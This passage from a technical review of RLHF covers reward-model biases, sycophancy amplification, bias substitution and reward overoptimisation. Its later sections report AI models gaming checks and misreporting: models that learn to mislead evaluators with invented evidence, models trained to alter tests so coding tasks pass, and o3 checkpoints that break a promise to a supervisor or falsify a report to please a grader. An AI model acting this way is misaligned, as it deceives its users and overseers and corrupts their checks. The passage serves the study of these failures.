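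People in this test disliked length and jargon when nothing else changed, so the bias toward both looks like reward-model error. The bias toward lists seems to come from people. Replacing human raters with AI judges would have made the bias toward flattery worse.

The training data may help explain how such an error arises. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time, even though people rejected jargon in the controlled test. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany useful detail, and a reward model trained only on which answer won can learn to reward the jargon instead. The previous section described the same problem in policies, where numbered lists spread because they tended to accompany correct answers.

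Responses with a list won 65.5% of the time against responses without one. If the list were the only reason, the score gap would be 0.64, and a policy that started out evenly split would use lists 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1. The real effect of formatting is probably smaller, because the list answers may also have been better in other ways. Even this rough calculation isn't possible for length, because the 60.1% figure measures only how often a reward model scored the longer version higher, and the policy depends on the size of the gap.

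Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing response, and trained the reward models on the altered pairs. The models' disagreement with the human majority, averaged over the five features, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the clearest gains on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly on lists and flattery, though by less than the margin of error. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the correction made them favour the features too little. When the researchers corrected length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models preferred the longer version 45.2% of the time, still more often than people did.

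### Correcting one bias can shift pressure to another

Fixing a reward model's preferences on a set of test pairs doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on it will improve. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The researchers compared length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At the highest setting, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so someone who checked only length and MMLU would have called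 the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as bias substitution, in which removing one bias moves the optimisation pressure to a related one. Length and expressed doubt are related because expressing doubt takes words. At λ = 8, the correction subtracts 0.8 for a ten-token caveat. If the reward model scores an answer 0.5 higher with the caveat, the corrected reward is therefore 0.3 lower with it. At the experiment's setting of β = 0.02, that gap multiplies the odds of omitting the caveat by exp(15), or about three million.

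A simpler explanation of the results, which doesn't require the reward model to score confident wording higher, is that the penalty directly removed caveats and perhaps some of the working that helped the model reach correct answers. The comparison with λ = 0 can't distinguish this from a shift towards confident wording that the reward model favours, but under both explanations the length penalty had an unintended effect.

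Developers usually evaluate such corrections on a fixed set of responses. This can miss problems because training moves the policy towards new responses, which depend on the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward can remove a bias, shift it or make the policy worse, depending only on the reference policy, while every score on the fixed set stays the same. Even an evaluator who knows the true quality of every response in the set cannot tell from it which outcome will occur.

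They also retested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to different prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the method should be judged by the correlation within prompts, not the pooled one.

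To detect substitution, a developer has to examine responses from a policy optimised on the corrected reward and measure features other than the targeted one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

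Length and sycophancy are also connected. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in their GRPO experiment.

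### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's wrong or unwarranted view, whether stated or implied. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, which are now several generations old. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

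Sharma and colleagues tested whether human ratings could be responsible for models' tendency to agree with users by analysing 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these labels to predict which response raters preferred. It was correct on 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' choices. But raters also favoured truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

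Training can greatly amplify a small preference for agreement. If agreement raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, a policy that starts evenly split will agree 92% of the time at β = 0.1. But when the user is wrong, the response that corrects them has an advantage in truthfulness. If the two advantages are equal, they cancel out and training doesn't change the policy.

Sharma and colleagues tested the conflict between agreement and accuracy with 266 common misconceptions. They chose each sycophantic response, which agreed with the misconception, as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored it above a bare correction 95% of the time. The model usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time.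 Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

These raters had not written the prompts, did not necessarily share the misconceptions, and could not look anything up. They may have chosen the sycophantic response because they wrongly believed it, not because they liked agreement, but the reward model receives the same vote in both cases.

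*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong, which the 2023 analysis hadn't done. It covered three datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

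| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims, as they should. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. These results show that the preference for agreement depends on who is rating, what they are rating and what instructions they have, which weakens the simple explanation that models learn to agree because people like being agreed with.

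Even ratings that reward agreement only when the user is right could produce a sycophantic model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on a dataset with many valid claims may learn to associate agreement in general with reward. That would be a reward-model error without any rater bias. The researchers analysed the ratings but didn't train models on them, so they don't show how often this happens.

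### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when optimising a reward makes a behaviour more common. Let A(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the exponential reward weight from the formula for π*. The formula's divisor, Z, is the average of w over the starting model's responses, so the share of agreeing responses after training is

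E_ref[A × w] / Z

where E_ref is an average over the starting model's responses. The share before training is E_ref[A]. Subtracting it, and using the fact that Z = E_ref[w], gives

change in agreement = (E_ref[A × w] − E_ref[A] × E_ref[w]) / Z = Cov(A, w) / Z

The covariance is positive if agreeing responses have a higher average weight than other responses, and negative if they have a lower average weight. The same equation applies to any behaviour, such as using lists or expressing doubt.

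Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, agreement has a reward of 1, and correction has a reward of 0. At β = 1, the weights are 2.72 and 1, so

- Z = 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52
- Cov(A, w) = 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36
- the change is 0.36/1.52 = 0.24

Agreement rises from 30% to about 54%, but falls to 14% if we swap the rewards. Optimisation reduces sycophancy wherever the reward favours correction, so it has no built-in sycophantic tendency.

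The average reward is enough to predict the direction only when the KL penalty is strong. As β shrinks, the weights depend increasingly on the highest-reward responses of each kind. In the last row of this table, agreeing responses have the higher average reward, but a few corrections score higher still.

| Rewards, with agreement starting at 30% | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
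| Agreement 1, correction 0 | 54% | 99.99% |
| Agreement 0, correction 1 | 14% | 0.002% |
| Agreement 1; a tenth of corrections 2, the rest 0 | 42% | 0.02% |

A model that is already confident of the facts is largely protected from learning to agree with a false belief when the penalty is strong, but at the settings developers normally use, it is protected only if agreement has a small reward advantage. Shapira and colleagues attribute the protection to the covariance, which is small when the model almost never agrees with the false belief. If agreement starts at 1% and has a reward advantage of 1, it rises to only 2.7% at β = 1, but to 99.6% at β = 0.1.

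Best-of-N follows a similar rule but weights each response by its rank among the starting model's responses instead of its exact score. If every agreeing response scores above every correction, the best of four samples is a correction only when all four are corrections. A model that agrees 30% of the time would then agree 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the time. If every correction scores above every agreeing response, agreement falls to 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

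The covariance depends on the starting model's responses, so the same reward model can make one policy more sycophantic and another less so. This may help explain a puzzling result from Sharma and colleagues (2023). Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model made a version of Claude 1.3 less likely to repeat users' mistakes, but repeating them became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The reward model usually preferred agreement to a bare correction but preferred an explained correction to agreement, so its effect could depend on which kind of correction a policy tends to write. Sharma and colleagues also observed sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and SFT contributed to it.

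### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also identify which rater preferences produce a reward that favours agreement. They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model describes raters exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing responses and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, taken over pairs with one of each. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, don't affect this gap.

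The reward can favour one kind of response on average even when another kind wins more votes. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing responses with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the votes, for log-odds of 0.41 each, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%, for log-odds of −4.60. The agreeing responses win 54% of all the votes, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average. If real votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, even the average log-odds can give the wrong direction, although they still give the right one when the preference is large compared with the model's errors.

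A developer can't remove the bias toward agreement just by including users from both sides of an issue in the training data. If raters reward agreement both with users who support a law and with users who oppose it, the model can learn to agree with each user.

### Testing the condition

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models give higher scores to agreement. Their prompts were questions in which the user suggests a tentative, usually wrong, answer, and conversations in which the user challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

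The three reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% they gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three, so the larger models were no better.

They then split the prompts into these two groups and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a separate Llama 3 model trained with SFT. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The researchers had defined the groups using scores from another model's responses, so this result didn't simply follow from the grouping. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, but this was only one pair of models.

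The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the change in both directions. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone as well as content, and a reward model might have scored the more encouraging tone higher. Some prompts had no wrong answer to correct, such as one in which the user guesses the assistant's favourite colour. Commercial developers use larger reward models trained on private data, which could produce quite different figures.

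Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether training amplifies rater habits, using an AI judge in place of human raters. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, they had Claude write one rubric that rewarded the value and another that rewarded its opposite. The prompt for writing the rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric penalised responses that challenged the user's position. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each rubric.

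After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3 after 1,000. This is still modest, particularly because the researchers had selected values that made a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others, as the covariance condition would predict if only some rubrics favour agreement.

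### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the policy that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts where the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

λ = max(0, β ln(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of corrections))

In the first row of the table, at β = 1, the ratio of the weights is 2.72 and λ is 1, which cancels the whole reward advantage and keeps agreement at 30%. In the last row, the average rewards differ by 0.8, but λ is only about 0.51 at β = 1 because the few excellent corrections offset part of that difference. At β = 0.1 they offset all of it, and λ is zero. Among all policies that don't raise agreement above its starting level, the one with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum.

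Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement score from the reward and found that best-of-N selection became less sycophantic. That result supports the idea of penalizing agreement, but it does not show whether the minimal version preserves more of the other benefits of training than a cruder penalty would.

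The penalty has several practical problems. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one value for all prompts on which the user is wrong. The developer must then identify those prompts, because penalising agreement everywhere would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as accepting the premise of a misleading question, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Because the penalty targets a single feature, it could also shift training pressure to other features, as the length penalty did. Even if it works perfectly, it only prevents an increase, so a model that starts out agreeing with 30% of false beliefs will still do so.

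### Users who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind or polite, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they share it and think a correction is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone who asks a question based on a misconception probably holds it. If so, using independent raters would make reward models less sycophantic.

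Nobody has tested this directly, and the evidence is mixed. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, as the conjecture predicts. But across all claims, the preference for agreement was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only play the part of a user. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt. A proper test would have prompt writers and independent raters judge the same pairs of responses.

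Developers also learn from the reactions of ordinary users, who nearly always rate answers to their own prompts. OpenAI partly blamed its overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Independent raters would not solve the whole problem. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues were independent of the user, but they still sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood.

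## When the score keeps rising and quality does not

Overoptimisation means training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means a better response. Either the reward model gives high scores to responses that raters would reject, or raters approve of a bad response because they can't see what is wrong with it. Rater bias is a separate problem, in which raters favour features such as length or agreement.

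### A reward model in place of people

Finding where quality peaks requires fresh human ratings at many points during training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy.

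As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two simple curves fitted the results:

- best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

The starting policy scores 0, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the improvement is lost. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. On these curves, quality falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-N and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

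The responses that best-of-N returns have a different distribution from single draws. To calculate the divergence, let u be the share of the starting model's responses that a given response outscores. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u), and the average of ln u is −1/N. So

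KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For best-of-16, the formula gives ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Best-of-1,000 gives 5.9 nats and best-of-60,000 about 10. The derivation assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound when this assumption fails. For example, if a model has only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, best-of-16 returns the better one almost every time, and the divergence is only about 0.69 nats (ln 2).

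With made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality under best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 and N is about 1,400. If b doubles to 0.4, the peak is half as high and comes at an N of about 12.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to N = 60,000. KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, though. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

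### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* was almost the same for every proxy size, and *b* shrank steadily as the proxy grew.

Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't change the gold score, while four times as much data improved it substantially. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

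Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The policy improves by less than its proxy score does, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

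The experiment may understate the problem because it used a gold reward model in place of human judges. That model had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may have shared mistakes that people would have noticed.

### Later measurements

The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall across training methods and model sizes. It occurs even in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

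The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons changes the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses and carries no information about any others. If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n responses is typically about σ√(2 ln n) above average. This leads to a limit on how much any policy can gain from the comparisons:

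gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. A policy with KL divergence K also can't gain more than σ√(2K), so the lower of the two limits applies.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the limits are equal at K = ln 601, or 6.4 nats. Moving the policy further can't raise the guaranteed ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would move this point only to 8.7 nats and raise the maximum gain by 17%.

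Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their square-root-of-a-logarithm rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, both for best-of-N and for a policy that weights responses by their scores. But a ceiling explains only why gains level off, not why quality then falls.

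There is less evidence about judges that write out their reasoning, a newer kind of reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges and larger policies were both associated with higher gold scores. The paper fitted six coefficients to only 16 configurations, so it warns against treating this result as a universal law.

### Does a KL penalty prevent overoptimisation?

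The usual case for the KL penalty as a safeguard goes roughly like this:

1. The reward model is fairly accurate on responses that the starting model often writes.
2. A policy with a small KL divergence from the starting model mostly writes such responses.
3. The few unusual responses it writes can't add much to its average reward.
4. The reward model's remaining errors are unrelated to quality.
5. So if a policy earns more reward under a KL penalty, its responses really are better.

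Premise 1 is reasonable if developers collect comparisons on the model's own responses, and premise 2 follows from what the divergence measures. Premise 3 depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that premise 3 fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

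For example, let the chance of an error above t be 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion. A policy could produce such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the starting model. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, and its KL divergence would be

0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15

The policy could do even better with errors that are larger but rarer. The table compares this with a light tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t). Both policies in the table gain at least 10 in average reward.

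| Size of error sought | How often the policy produces it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, a policy can therefore achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while its responses are no better on average than that model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the target distribution π* also fails, because its divisor Z is infinite for every β.

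The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training produces them. A policy would hardly ever sample a one-in-a-billion response, so training would rarely reinforce it. Limiting the size of the reward also rules out the problem.

Evidence on ordinary text suggests that real reward models' scores have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and found them close to a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Scores on random tokens were harder to classify, and no search can cover every possible response.

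Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-N would make the same choices. But when they trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the proxy score generally kept increasing.

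Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence prevented the collapse. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y), and the squaring heavily penalizes a large increase in the probability of a rare response. In the heavy-tailed example above, the two policies would have Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty would rise rather than fall as the errors became rarer.

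Reward scores that are light-tailed on ordinary text may become heavy-tailed under optimisation. When the same researchers trained a policy to look for weaknesses in a reward model, heavy-tailed scores appeared without any artificial change. Under the KL penalty, a separate reward model's score again rose and then fell.

The argument depends on premise 4 even when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so if their reward models' errors were light-tailed, those errors must have been related to quality.

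Quality can stop rising with the score even if the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. For example, quality might be normally distributed, with the reward model making errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average. An extremely high score would then almost always belong to one of those responses, because a large error is more likely than extraordinary quality. Selecting for ever higher scores would never raise the policy's quality more than one standard deviation above average.

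Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. It affected quality only by keeping the policy from moving as far, which ending training sooner would also have done. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Early stopping and ensembles

Early stopping works if the developer knows when quality peaks. The developer can't tell this from the reward-model score, which is still rising at that point, and needs fresh human ratings or a better judge that played no part in training. Small timing errors do little harm because the quality curve is fairly flat near its peak. On the best-of-N curve, a policy that overshoots the peak's KL divergence by 44% keeps 96% of the maximum gain.

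Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Suppose three models give response A scores of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.4, and response B scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. A has the higher average, 1.3 against 1.1, only because of the suspicious 3.0. If the developer uses the lowest score instead, B ranks higher, with 1.0 against 0.4. Aouad and colleagues cite several earlier works in which such ensembles, or other cautious ways of scoring, reduced overoptimisation. But an ensemble can catch only errors that its members don't share. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned to treat length as a sign of quality, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that a long response is good.

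Updating the reward model with ratings of the policy's latest responses addresses the problem more directly, but all these remedies depend on someone being able to recognise a bad response.

### When raters miss the error

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model's output is hard to check. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, had the passage and three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program. The evaluators, 10 students who knew Python, had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could write tests and run the code.

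The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on general Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward imitated what their evaluators tended to do but was not learned from ratings.

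| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general votes | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. For the model trained on general votes, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8, against the 9.4-point rise in approval. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% and was easier to recognize as wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate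 and misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems in the code behind these figures, which makes them weaker evidence than they look that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them, and it never showed the passages to the reward models. The policy couldn't work out the right answer to those questions, and the reward models couldn't have rewarded it for doing so, so the main way to score well was to argue persuasively.

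Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version trained on general votes with the full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to incomplete passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from the full passages. They didn't re-run the other two versions or repeat the human study.

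*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. That describes some rating work fairly, but it makes the result narrower. People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, but the training setup had given those models little chance to be right. The criticism applies less to the programming result. The code cut off only about 30% of those prompts, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this and related problems explained most of the effect.

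*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, a 48% increase. In a set of marketplace conversations, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

The score can keep rising without quality improving even when a model has no information about how it is scored. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold if models could manipulate the score deliberately. The work on OpenAI's o3 by Højmark and colleagues is relevant to this possibility because it tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

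The researchers instilled such beliefs through fine-tuning rather than in the prompt, where a capable model might recognise them as a test. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. The researchers trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, so they contained no AI behaviour to imitate. If each copy tends to do what its documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The documents included the other party's preference because a model trying to help its users might otherwise assume that they want what the grader rewards.

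Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They began with harmless coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training.

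They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

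Training that rewards cheating also seems to strengthen the tendency to follow a grader's supposed preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models that learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

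These results don't show that training on human ratings makes a model seek its raters' approval. The documents described an automatic code grader, the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Coding tasks often contain clear clues about what the grader checks, such as visible unit tests, but chatbot conversations usually don't. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might reason about graders when it writes code but, in ordinary chat, rely on simpler habits that satisfy users.

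## What happens to the variety of outputs

A fine-tuned model may repeat itself more than the model it started from. How much more depends on whether we count repeated words or repeated ideas, because two answers can express the same idea in different words, or share most of their words and contradict each other.

### Wording, meaning and stance

Suppose a model writes four metaphors about time:

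- Time is a river.
- The years flow past like water.
- We drift downstream through our days.
- Each hour joins the current.

Of these 21 words, 20 are different, but every line compares time to flowing water. Another model writes "Time is a river", "Time is a thief", "Time is a tailor" and "Time is a fire". These lines contain only 7 different words out of 16, but each compares time to something different.

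Measures of wording count distinct words and short phrases and correct for length, because longer texts repeat more words by chance. Measures of meaning use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Semantic variety is usually one minus the average similarity between all pairs of responses.

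Embeddings can miss disagreement. "Remote work makes people more productive" and "Remote work makes people less productive" have the same topic and nearly the same words. To pick up the difference in stance, researchers use a classifier that estimates how likely one sentence is to imply another and how likely it is to contradict it. Logical variety is one minus the average of

P(implies) − P(contradicts)

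The score is 0 if all the responses imply each other, 1 if they neither imply nor contradict each other, and above 1 if they contradict each other more than they agree.

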